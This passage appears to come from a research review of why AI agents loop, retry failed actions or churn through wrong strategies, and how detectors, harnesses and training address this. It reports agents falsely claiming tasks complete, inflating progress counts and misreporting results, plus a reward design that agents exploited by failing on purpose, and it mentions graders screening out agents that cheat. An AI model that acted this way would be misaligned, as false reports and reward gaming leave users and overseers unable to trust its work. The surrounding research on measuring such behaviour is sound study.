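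The developers did not trust the rule for the leading models, where it also flagged harmless scrolling and taps that landed close together. When agents worked from screenshots alone, about 10% of taps by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 12% of taps by GPT-5.4, came just before another tap within 60 pixels. The developers read such pairs as a missed button and a second try. The rate fell to about zero when agents could select a button by name. These data suggest that a second tap a few pixels away is usually a correction, so a rule that ignores small differences between taps would mistake the correction for a repeat.

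Kumar and colleagues reviewed long runs by hand. Their agent failed 71 of 361 desktop tasks, and six of those failures reached the 100-step limit. Four of the six were loops. In three, the agent reopened the same pivot-table wizard (a spreadsheet tool for summarising data) about every 15 steps while switching between the mouse, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it retyped one snippet of code five times. In the other two runs, the agent was still making varied progress when it reached the limit, so reaching the limit was not enough to show a loop.

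The sequence rule agreed with the human reading on 12 of 15 long runs. With so few runs, the 95% binomial interval for the true rate of agreement is wide, from about 52% to 96%. The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The rule flagged an agent that was legitimately formatting the cells of a table one at a time. It also missed strategy churn, in which an agent rotates through different wrong approaches without learning from any of them, because churn repeats no sequence of actions. Telling a new approach from a reworded old one is a separate problem that sequence matching can't solve.

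The rule is also slow, because it needs a span of more than 40 steps. The median failed run in this study lasted 23 steps, so most ended before the rule could have fired. A shorter span would catch more failed runs but would probably flag more table formatting too.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a much weaker agent, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, on the same tasks. Repetition predicted its failures fairly well. The rate of repeated actions scored 0.746 and the rate of identical consecutive thoughts scored 0.740, where 0.5 is chance. For the stronger agent, repetition was not among the leading signals, and the best was the amount of text the model wrote. This fits the result from *iOSWorld*. Detectors that look for repeated actions work best on weak agents, whose loops a human reader would spot at a glance anyway.

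Another of their signals fires when an agent's reasoning contains a phrase such as "different approach" or "going in circles" but its action repeats one of the previous three. Adding this signal, along with the rates of such phrases and of Escape key presses, raised the score for predicting failure only from 0.794 to 0.797, even though an agent that announces a change and then makes none is close to looping by definition.

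The graph measures have a similar weakness. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied them to 4,000 runs, pairing SWE-agent and OpenHands with four models. Graphs of unsolved tasks were generally larger and had more repeats. In the most extreme case, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral failed 183 times to edit one file before hitting its spending limit. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, most measures did not clearly separate solved from unsolved tasks. That model tended to run several rounds of tests on its patches, which adds arrows back to old nodes whether or not the patch is right.

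They also checked their general warning signs, such as a large loop or a long stretch in one phase, by reading a sample of flagged runs. Some flags raised while an agent was finding the bug or editing code pointed to real inefficiency, but none raised while it was checking its work did. This is a good reason to treat repeated testing differently from repeated editing.

A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues added a live monitor to SWE-agent that messages the agent when it detects a possible problem, such as being stuck looking for the bug. The agent keeps its history and can ignore the message. On 86 tasks where earlier runs had repeatedly shown problems, they report that about 94% of monitored runs had none and that the rate of solved tasks rose by 11.9% on average. The 94% figure is partly circular because the monitor's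 own rules define what counts as a problem, so the rise in solved tasks is better evidence that the messages helped.

Ending a run when an alarm fires is riskier. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping every run at their broader alarm, which combines several signs of trouble, would save 27% of steps but cut the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

### Waiting, rerunning and bulk edits

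Four ordinary situations produce repeated actions that are often right.

Suppose an agent starts a job that should take 40 minutes and checks on it every five. It runs the same status command eight times, and the first seven return "running". These checks are useful because the job progresses without further action from the agent, so the status should eventually change, and each "running" shows that the job hasn't finished early. A rule that flags three identical commands in a row would still flag the agent at the third check. If the third check shows that the job has crashed, however, a fourth and fifth check are empty retries.

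Whether a repeated request is part of a loop can depend on its timing. When a service refuses a request under a rate limit, with a 60-second wait before retrying, an agent that immediately resends the request several times is looping, while one that waits a minute and then resends it is doing what it should. The two transcripts can contain identical calls, in which case only timestamps distinguish them.

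Flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is correct, are harder because nothing needs to change between one run and the next. Suppose that, before the first run, a real bug and a flaky test are equally likely. With a real bug the test always fails, and with a flaky test it fails one time in five. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next run passes is

0.8 × 0.2ⁿ / (1 + 0.2ⁿ).

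The chance that the next run passes is 13% after one failure, 3% after two and 0.6% after three. If the test is quick, rerunning it once is reasonable, because a pass would show that the test is flaky. By the fourth run, the agent has almost no reason to expect a pass. The command and output are the same each time, so a detector that uses only those can't locate the point where rerunning stopped making sense. That point also varies by test, since an agent that knows a test fails half the time should be willing to rerun it more times.

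An agent that successfully applies one edit to eighty files is not retrying anything, because each file is a new subgoal and no failure comes before it. A detector that ignores file names would still flag the third edit. Kumar and colleagues' rule made the same kind of mistake with table formatting. But if the first edit fails because the agent lacks permission to write anywhere in the folder, trying the other 79 files would be a loop, even though every call names a different file.

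In all these cases, a retry should count as empty if the agent had no reason to expect a different result, given what the transcript showed at the time. A well-timed status check is a good decision even if it returns nothing useful, and a pointless resend is still empty even if it succeeds because a server happened to recover.

It can be hard to judge whether an agent had good reason to retry a failed call. The agent can always write "perhaps it will work this time", and a reader who knows how the run ended may overestimate how predictable the failure was. The reason should therefore rest on something in the record, such as elapsed time, a changed file or input, or evidence that the result varies by chance. If none of these applies, and a call repeats a failed one with only cosmetic changes and returns the same result, a reader can fairly safely call it an empty retry.

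Kumar and colleagues suggest that a practical loop breaker needs to check for a sign of progress, such as a completed milestone or a changed file. With that check, it would not have stopped the agent that was formatting a table. But it could still stop the agent waiting on the 40-minute job, because no milestone passes during the wait. It could also miss an agent that tries one wrong approach after another, because that agent changes files constantly.

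### Why models repeat a call that has just failed

When a call fails, a standard harness adds both the call and its error to the transcript. Language models tend to copy text that is already in their context, so this record may make the model more likely to repeat the failed call. Gumaan's experiments suggest that, in very small models, this copying contributes more to looping than a failure to understand the error message.

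Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Most of the tests used a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. For each item he fixed one faulty call and measured how probable the model found that exact call before and after the failure entered the transcript:

G = log P(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log P(failed call | transcript with the attempt and its error)

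G is positive when the error message makes the failed call less likely. It was negative for every model, and the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct call, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was much smaller.

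To separate copying from misunderstanding, he replaced the error with an acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. This version still produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm came from the call's presence in the transcript. He then varied how the harness recorded the failure. The table shows how each change affected the log-probability of a repeat, relative to the standard transcript.

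| Change to the transcript | Effect on repeating |
|---|---|
| Error cut to a bare category name | −0.28 (could be chance) |
| Error expanded with a hint at the right argument | −0.20 (could be chance) |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same failure recorded twice | +3.33 |
| Same failure recorded three times | +4.03 |
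| Failed call replaced by a short description of the error | −13.22 |

Better error messages and the instruction had little effect. Extra copies of the call made a repeat more likely, which suggests that a loop strengthens itself as it continues. Removing the call had by far the largest effect. A note that attempt 1 had failed, with no diagnosis, worked about as well as the fuller description.

These measurements hold the situation fixed, so Gumaan also let one model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, act freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. In this test, a run counts as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

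| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Repeat blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Call replaced by description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Description and block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Repeated failures fell with the instruction, but the drop is small enough to be chance. The model also solved about four more tasks, which probably isn't chance, but Gumaan doesn't claim to know the cause. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

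When the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the harness blocks the repeat by making that last token impossible to choose. This cut repetition sharply, but the model solved no additional tasks. Gumaan found the same rate of repeats after sorting the arguments, and concluded that the model was writing different calls rather than reordering the arguments of the same call.

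One of his examples casts doubt on that. Under the standard harness, the model made the same faulty file-writing call five times. With the block in place, it made the call once, then made it four more times with scraps of the error message added as an extra argument. By the definition of a loop, the agent was as stuck as before, but sorting arguments doesn't reveal these calls as repeats, so the 8% figure is probably too low.

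Deleting the failed step and starting again made repetition far worse. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same transcript produced the same call. A harness that adds some randomness to the choice would avoid part of this problem, but the agent would still have lost the evidence that the call fails, so it would have no reason to try something else.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current agents. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, and two of the six models never repeated a failed call verbatim when Gumaan had them always choose the most probable next token. He tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters and declines to predict at what size the effect would vanish. Copying also cannot fully explain why a web agent scrolls back and forth, because that agent gets no error message to ignore.

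In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to repeat a failed action in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills in several tokens at once, the most confident first. They suggest that the text of an action that has just failed gives the model an easy way to fill the blanks, so the model settles on it before the error has had any influence. Sampling more candidates from a stuck model produced plausible alternatives, which suggests that the model could generate other actions but gave them too little weight.

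Qiu and colleagues tested whether an agent's goal affected its preference for repeating a failed action. At 208 points in a simulated household where an action had just failed, they replaced the agent's goal with ten others and measured how strongly the model favoured the failed action over a sensible alternative. A model called LLaDA favoured the failed action by almost the same amount whatever the goal. The researchers then had the model choose the candidate action that, together with the history, best allowed it to reconstruct the task description. This raised the average success rate in 13 of 16 comparisons. In LLaDA's best case, the rate rose from 8.7% to 16.2%.

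The goal-swapping result means that the number of retries is not a reliable measure of persistence. If the model would have favoured the same action under a different goal, even a long series of retries is no evidence that it was pursuing this one.

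## When a new attempt is a new strategy

An agent can change its command after every failure and still make the same mistake each time. To distinguish this from a real change of approach, a reader needs a rule for deciding whether two attempts use the same strategy. Variety looks like a good sign in a transcript, so a rule that counts small changes as new strategies can make a looping agent look productive.

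### Five ways to write to a read-only directory

Suppose an agent has to save a report in /workspace, a directory mounted read-only. It tries to write the file with a shell redirect, then cp, then tee, then a short Python script, and then Python again with a different name for the file. Each attempt fails with the error "Read-only file system".

Counting by command text gives five strategies. Counting by tool gives four, because two of the attempts use Python, and counting by file gives two. But all five attempts depend on the directory accepting writes, so counting by assumption gives one. That seems right, because changing the tool or file name was not going to help.

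The file rule can also miss a new strategy. If the agent now remounts the directory with write access and saves the report under its original name, it has dealt with the obstacle, but the rule counts this as a repeat because the agent has tried that file before.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a matching rule to line up different runs of the same coding task. It treats two actions as equivalent if their content is identical, if they target the same function or class, or if they touch line ranges that overlap by at least 30%. Two terminal commands match if they do the same kind of job, such as searching, and more than half of the distinct words across the two commands appear in both. The rule is reasonable for lining up runs, but it would match two edits that put opposite fixes into one function, so it can't show whether an agent has changed its diagnosis of a bug.

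Counting strategies by their assumptions also needs a qualification, because every attempt depends on many assumptions. The Python script, for example, doesn't depend on cp working, as the earlier attempts did. If dropping any single assumption made a strategy new, the five attempts would count as different strategies after all.

An attempt uses a new strategy, relative to an earlier failure, if it drops at least one assumption that the transcript gives reason to suspect caused that failure. The error "Read-only file system" casts serious doubt on only one assumption, that the agent can write to that file system, and all the later attempts keep it. If the message had been only "write failed", cp itself might also have been the cause, and switching to Python would have been a sensible test. The attempt must drop such an assumption for every earlier failure at the same subgoal. Otherwise, an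 agent that alternated between two failed approaches would count as changing strategy every time.

Under this rule, the same command can be a new strategy after one error but not after another. For example, running cp as an administrator is a new strategy after "Permission denied", because the original user may lack the necessary rights. It isn't one after "Read-only file system", because administrators can't write to a read-only mount either.

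The rule is harder to apply than a text comparison, since agents rarely write down their assumptions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. Its first command used sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, and failed with "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked those rights, although it had them from the start. Its next three commands all called sudo again, even as it changed the planned location from /srv to /tmp. Before the last of them, it announced that it would do without sudo, then issued the same command as before. It finally created the directory inside its home folder, /root, which is the administrator's home folder.

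This agent tried three approaches if we count by location, but all three rested on the same false belief about its permissions. The error had shown only that the program was missing. Zhao and colleagues found that unverified assumptions of this kind caused 30.7% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs, more than any other cause. Identifying assumptions is therefore worthwhile, even if readers will sometimes disagree about them.

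### Breaking an assumption on purpose

If researchers deliberately break an assumption, they don't have to infer it from the transcript. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that deliberately breaks assumptions in command-line tasks.

First, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. If at least one attempt passes, the same model, in a separate role, reads the runs and lists the assumptions the agent made, such as that a directory is writable or that a tool behaves normally. It then proposes changes to the environment that would make one of these assumptions false. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same, and the agent is not told about the change.

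AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. It also rejects the task if, in any of those attempts, GPT-5.5 passes without adapting or tries to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Agents normally do this with nohup, a utility that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI put a script in front of nohup that blocks the launch, but the server can still be started without nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, dropped nohup and completed the task. In another, the same model kept issuing launch commands that used nohup and failed all three tests. Any differences between those commands did not amount to a new strategy, because they all still assumed that nohup would work.

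Singh and colleagues ran seven models on the original and changed tasks, five times each, in the same harness with a 32-turn limit. On their main set of 140 task pairs, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On two other sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. AGNI discards any change that leaves the original solution working, so these figures don't estimate how much ordinary software changes would hurt an agent. They are better evidence of how the models compare.

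GPT-5.5 then labelled every turn of the runs on changed tasks by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing, retrying or revising. A retry repeats a failed strategy or makes a superficial change that keeps the failed assumption. An attempt that drops the assumption to get past the obstacle is a revision. The table covers the main set and lists retries as "same-strategy retry".

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Runs with a same-strategy retry | Chance that the next step is another |
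|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 35% |

The last column separates the models more clearly than the one before it. The three models that coped best with the changes followed one same-strategy retry with another at most 10% of the time, compared with at least 35% for the other four. GPT-5.4-mini made such retries in fewer runs than Kimi-2.6, but after making one, it made another on the next step about half the time. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a single repeat is a quick check that the failure wasn't a fluke, while several in a row suggest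 that the agent isn't using the result.

The models also differed in what they did after noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised in 47.1%. Grok's largest drop was between recognising the change and diagnosing its cause. A revision counts only if it got past the obstacle, so the 47.1% excludes runs in which Grok tried something new that failed.

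The comparison is not entirely fair to Grok, which ran in a non-reasoning mode while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort. But this can't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran with reasoning off and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the changed tasks.

When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average. So the agents could usually have handled the new conditions, and much of the difficulty lay in finding out what those conditions were. (Knowing in advance also saves turns, which may account for some of the recovery.)

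Even the strongest model sometimes noticed a problem but did not try a new strategy. In one task, an agent had to count error messages in log files that AGNI had stored in a different text encoding. The usual search command ran without an error and found nothing. One GPT-5.5 run found the zero counts suspicious, repeated the search, and then reported that the logs contained none of the words. A run by the weaker GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the counts right.

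### Variety without diagnosis

The AGNI results suggest that the value of a change in strategy depends heavily on what came before it, so counting distinct strategies is not enough to measure productive persistence. For all seven models, runs in which the agent revised its strategy after a diagnosis succeeded more often than runs in which it revised without one. The success rates were 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without for GPT-5.5, and 64% and 20% for Grok-4.20. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest difference, at 86% and 70%.

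This doesn't prove that diagnosing caused the success. A change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around. The judge was also given each run's result and a description of the change. It may therefore have found diagnoses more readily in runs that passed, although it was instructed not to infer them from the result.

One pair of runs shows how the difference can arise. GPT-OSS-120B had to produce one configuration file for each software release in a table. AGNI had repeated the table's header line further down, so a script that skipped only the first line produced four files instead of three. In one run, the model read the table, found the second header and rebuilt the files correctly. In the other, it guessed that a blank line had caused the problem, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, and declared the task complete with four files still there. The model changed its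 approach after the first result in both runs, but it looked for the cause in only one.

The most serious objection to counting strategies is that any rule that counts different approaches will give a high count to strategy churn, or rotating through wrong approaches. Suppose a web server won't start. An agent reinstalls it, changes its port, downgrades Python and rewrites the configuration, all without opening the log, which shows that a file is missing. If the transcript contains no clue to the cause, each step drops an assumption that could still explain the failure. All four steps then count as new strategies, even if the reader counts only steps that drop such an assumption.

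If the agent had read the log, the same four steps would count as one strategy, because they would all have kept the assumption that the file exists. The rule therefore catches churn that ignores evidence, but not churn that comes from failing to gather any. To catch the second kind, a reader also has to ask whether a quick check would have ruled out some of the suspected causes. If there were no log or other way to inspect the fault, trying the four repairs in turn could be sensible.

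Churn may also use many steps. Zhao and colleagues examined what agents did after a run became unrecoverable, meaning that no later step put it right. They studied seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and human annotators settled them. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after runs became unrecoverable. In 15%, the agent mainly repeated one approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of those steps.

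Not all of the first group is churn, because an agent can also stick with one wrong diagnosis. But the figures suggest that a detector that checks only for repetition would miss a larger source of waste than the one it catches. They don't show how many steps an agent could have saved, because Zhao and colleagues identified the point of no return in hindsight.

They also report that successful and failed runs received visible signs of error about equally often (74% and 72%), but that the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed runs. These figures suggest that responsiveness matters more than variety, though the true difference in response rates is probably smaller. The count for failed runs stops when the run becomes unrecoverable, at about step 12 in the median case, so those agents had less time to respond.

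### Passing by trial and error

An agent that churns will sometimes find the answer. Sahoo and colleagues call a successful run a "Lucky Pass" if they rate its process as poor. They studied 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands harness, and classified 122 (10.7%) as Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

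One method rates a run by merging at least five other successful runs on the same task into a branching map of known solutions. It then scores how much of the map the run covers and how well the run's order of exploring, editing and checking matches the map. Successful runs that score below 47 out of 100 count as lucky.

The name covers several different things. An automatic classifier put 42 of the 122 runs under "brute-force convergence", in which the agent reaches a correct patch through repeated, poorly connected attempts. These are the runs that resemble churn, and they make up only 3.7% of all successes. Another 41 were partial fixes that the tests failed to catch, 19 were short runs with no checking, and 5 explored far too much. The remaining 15 weren't lucky, because they reached valid solutions that differed from the usual ones. A measure that compares runs with known solutions can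 mistake that difference for poor work.

Part of the score may also count against good persistence. Sahoo and colleagues calculate the coherence of a run as

coherence = (F + C) / (F + C + B) × (1 − r / n).

F is the number of forward moves between phases, such as from exploring to editing, and C is the number of moves into planning or bookkeeping. B is the number of backward moves, r is the number of blind retries and n is the number of moves of all kinds. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

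Going from a check back to exploring counts as a backward move. Suppose an agent explores, edits and runs the tests, which fail. It goes back to the code to find out why, edits again, and the tests pass. Four of its five moves are forward, so its coherence is 0.8, compared with 1 for an agent that succeeded the first time, even though it moved backward to diagnose the failure. Coherence makes up only 25% of the score that decides whether a run is classified as lucky, so one such return wouldn't normally get a run classified as lucky by itself, though several might.

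Despite these faults, the lucky passes show that success isn't proof of productive persistence. In lucky runs that contained blind retries, each instance of blind retrying wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the highest-rated successes. Blind trial and error can be tolerable for fixing a bug when tests are fast and every edit is reversible. It is much more worrying in an agent that will later work where attempts use a lot of resources or can't be undone.

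### Switching too early

Counting distinct strategies also favors agents that drop a good approach before testing it properly, as one agent in the Mehtiyev and Assunção data did. The most direct research on this problem is on reasoning models, which work through a question at length in text before answering.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, mainly on difficult mathematics problems. It divided each answer into "thoughts", with a new thought starting wherever the model genuinely changed its approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". Wrong answers contained 418% more switches than correct ones and were 225% longer. As with the length of agent runs, difficulty could explain much of this, because the models switched more on harder problems.

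To separate premature switching from plain inability, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked whether any abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. They measured the waste with an underthinking score, averaged over the N wrong answers:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Tᵢ is the length of wrong answer i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the length up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer contains no correct thought, the two are equal and the answer scores 0. In one example, QwQ produced a workable idea within the first 411 tokens, then moved on through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess at token 7,681. That answer scored 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

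They report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This figure is less reliable than it might seem. Two language models that were given the correct answer judged the thoughts, and a thought counted as correct if either model was fully confident in it. In a test on 90 examples, this method wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If such errors are independent, an answer made up of ten incorrect thoughts has an 87% chance of appearing to contain a correct one (1 − 0.818¹⁰). The errors may well be correlated, but a long answer still gives the judges many chances to make one.

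An intervention by Wang, Liu and colleagues provides better evidence. They cut the odds of each switching word by a factor of about 20 during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per answer, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. So early switching probably did QwQ some harm, while most of DeepSeek-R1's switches seem to have made little difference. Instructing DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway didn't help; its accuracy was 72.4%.

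These models date from late 2024 and early 2025. A model reasoning about mathematics gets no error message when an approach fails, but an agent usually gets some response from its environment, which can justify a quick change of approach. *SmartSwitch* (2025), a later study of the same problem, argues that switching is harmful only when it is frequent and hasty.

A researcher can test whether a switch was hasty by returning to the point just before it and preventing the model from switching. *Retro-Search* (2025) does this with reasoning models, blocking the switching words for the next step and letting the model continue several times. If the continuations often reach the right answer, the model gave up on the approach too soon. Testing an agent this way would also require restoring its files and any running programs to their earlier state, which is more work but often possible in a test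 environment.

### Training agents to adapt

If agents often keep a failed assumption, training might teach them to drop it. Singh and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat the attempts that did better than its others at the same task. They also tried ECHO, which additionally trains the model to predict the terminal's output.

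The table shows success on the main test set. The last column is success on changed tasks divided by success on original ones. Every method from the "GRPO, half changed tasks" row down uses AGNI's changed tasks in training.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
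| GRPO, half changed tasks (unpaired) | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, half changed tasks (paired) | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Paired, with purpose labels | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |
| Same, plus reward for recovery and checking | 69.6% | 38.0% | 55% |
| Same, plus reward for diagnosed exploration | 53.9% | 25.1% | 47% |
| Same, plus reward for exploration and completion | 67.0% | 38.8% | 58% |

Ordinary training made the model better at both kinds of task but did not close the gap between them. With GRPO, the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. A gap can grow just because a model that solves more of the original tasks has more success to lose. The share kept avoids this problem, and with GRPO it stayed at 20%. ECHO nearly doubled the share, although it also widened the gap to 42.4 points. Learning to predict the terminal's output may have helped the model deal with unexpected results.

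Singh and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 8,000 and replaced half of them with versions set in changed environments. In the paired set, the model saw the same 4,000 tasks in original and changed form, while in the unpaired set the changed tasks were versions of tasks it did not otherwise see. Training on either set more than doubled success on new changed tasks compared with ordinary GRPO, with little or no drop in success on the original tasks. On a harder set from a different source, paired training raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

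The agent then had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels, and rewarding only success, raised the rate on changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. Adding the labels to the already trained model's instructions, without further training, raised it only to 32.6%.

Rewarding the behaviours directly worked much less well. The reward for diagnosed exploration gave the agent credit for each new fix it tried after a failure, up to two, if it had first labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. With this reward, diagnosis or revision within two commands of a failure rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the agent's success rate fell on both kinds of task, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%.

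The design of the reward may explain this. Each new fix added 0.1 in a run that passed, and having any failed command subtracted 0.05. A successful run could therefore gain up to 0.15 by failing first and then trying two fixes, while a run with no failures gained nothing from this part of the reward. Singh and colleagues had cut the reward for runs that didn't pass so that an agent could not gain from failures there, but the incentive remained in runs that passed. The reward also depended on labels the agent chose and on whether a fix was new, not on whether the diagnosis was correct.

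The other two rewards also affected the agent's behavior but barely affected success on changed tasks. Rewarding recovery and a final check raised the rate of checking after the last change from 49.4% to 87.3%. Success on original tasks rose by about five points, but success on changed tasks only went from 37.9% to 38.0%. Adding rewards for checking and finishing to the exploration reward undid the damage that reward had caused, but the resulting 38.8% on changed tasks is too close to 37.9% to count as an improvement.

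## Progress measured as verified work

Singh and colleagues' reward for new fixes produced more activity but less success. Counting the parts of the goal that the grader confirms as done is a more direct way to tell whether retries move the work forward. This count is the run's verified progress, and it is easiest to define when the goal is a number of items, such as fifty files to find or twenty records to correct.

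### Counting accepted items

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, built a benchmark called PushBench out of goals like these. Each task has a target count N, a budget and a grader V, where V(x) = 1 if the grader accepts item x and 0 if it doesn't. Let Dₜ be the set of distinct items the agent has submitted by step t. The verified count is

validₜ = |{x ∈ Dₜ : V(x) = 1}|

and the run is complete once validₜ ≥ N. Submitting the same item twice adds nothing, because Dₜ is a set. The other definitions compare this count with how the run ended or what the agent reported:

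- A false completion is a final message that claims the task is done while the verified count is below N.
- A premature stop is an end to the run below N without such a claim. Stopping to ask the user a question counts.
- Progress inflation is reporting a higher count than the verified one. The size of a reporting error is |reported − valid| / max(1, N).
- Repeated work is resubmitting an item, redoing a unit that has already passed, or retrying a failed unit without changing the verified count.

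Suppose an agent has to find 50 test files. It submits 60 file names, of which 11 are repeats, and the grader accepts 34 of the 49 distinct ones. If the agent then announces that it has found all 50, this is a false completion, with progress inflated by 16 files and a reporting error of 16/50, or 0.32. If it had reported 34 and stopped, the run would be a premature stop with no reporting error. If it had still been searching when the budget ran out, the run would be neither a false completion nor a premature stop. Verified progress is 34 in all three cases, so classifying a run also requires knowing how it ended.

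PushBench can treat every voluntary stop below the target as premature because Cai and colleagues chose tasks that should be achievable. Where the target may be out of reach, we can't tell from a low count whether a stop was justified. PushBench's definition of completion also ignores wrong submissions, which only use up the agent's budget, so an agent could reach the target by submitting every file it came across without judging any of them.

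### Why blocking early stops was not enough

PushBench has two main sets of tasks. In the collection tasks, the agent searches a copy of a Python project for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a given kind. In the work-unit tasks, it must finish 3, 5, 10 or 20 small jobs, such as checking a field in a data file, and submit each one after its checker passes. Cai and colleagues kept the jobs fairly easy so that failures would more likely reflect a lack of persistence than a lack of skill.

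They ran three OpenAI models in three versions of a harness. The standard version carries out whatever the agent asks. The second doesn't let the run end before the agent reaches the target. The third also keeps track of progress. In the collection tasks, it removes duplicate submissions and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page. In the work-unit tasks, it keeps a list of pending, attempted and passed jobs and sends the agent back to unfinished ones. The table shows the share of tasks completed, out of 36 collection tasks and 24 work-unit tasks.

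| Model | Tasks | Standard | Stops blocked | Progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Collection | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Collection | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Collection | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Work units | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Work units | 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work units | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Blocking early stops mostly made the agents work longer without finishing their tasks. On the work-unit tasks in the standard harness, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 11 of 24 runs and ran out of budget in the other 13. With early stops blocked, it ran out of budget in all 24. GPT-4.1 got more jobs accepted when it couldn't stop early (2.4 per run, up from 0.9), but it still finished no tasks.

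GPT-5.4 did not get a single job accepted in either of the first two harnesses, but these zeros probably reflect a poor match between model and harness more than a lack of persistence. It seems unlikely that the newest of the three models failed every easy job because it gave up too soon. Cai and colleagues describe runs that kept inspecting files and never submitted anything, so the model may not have identified how to submit its work. In Letta, a harness with general-purpose memory, the same model completed 46% of these tasks with no blocking or tracking.

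Cai and colleagues tested which parts of the tracking harness produced the 72% on the collection tasks, using GPT-4.1 and a second base harness built on a framework called LangGraph. Filtering out duplicates ended repeated submissions but completed no more tasks than blocking stops did. Recording which search pages the agent had seen raised completion to 44%. Reaching 72% also required a buffer of files that had appeared in the search results but that the agent had not submitted. The harness therefore seems to have submitted some files itself, which is a good strategy when wrong submissions carry no penalty. This may explain why three models that scored between 3% and 31% in the standard harness all scored near 70% in this one.

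### Persistence of a model in a harness

An observed level of persistence therefore depends on both the model and the harness. For example, with the same standard rules and collection tasks, 11% of GPT-5.4's submissions were duplicates in the first base harness, compared with 66% in LangGraph.

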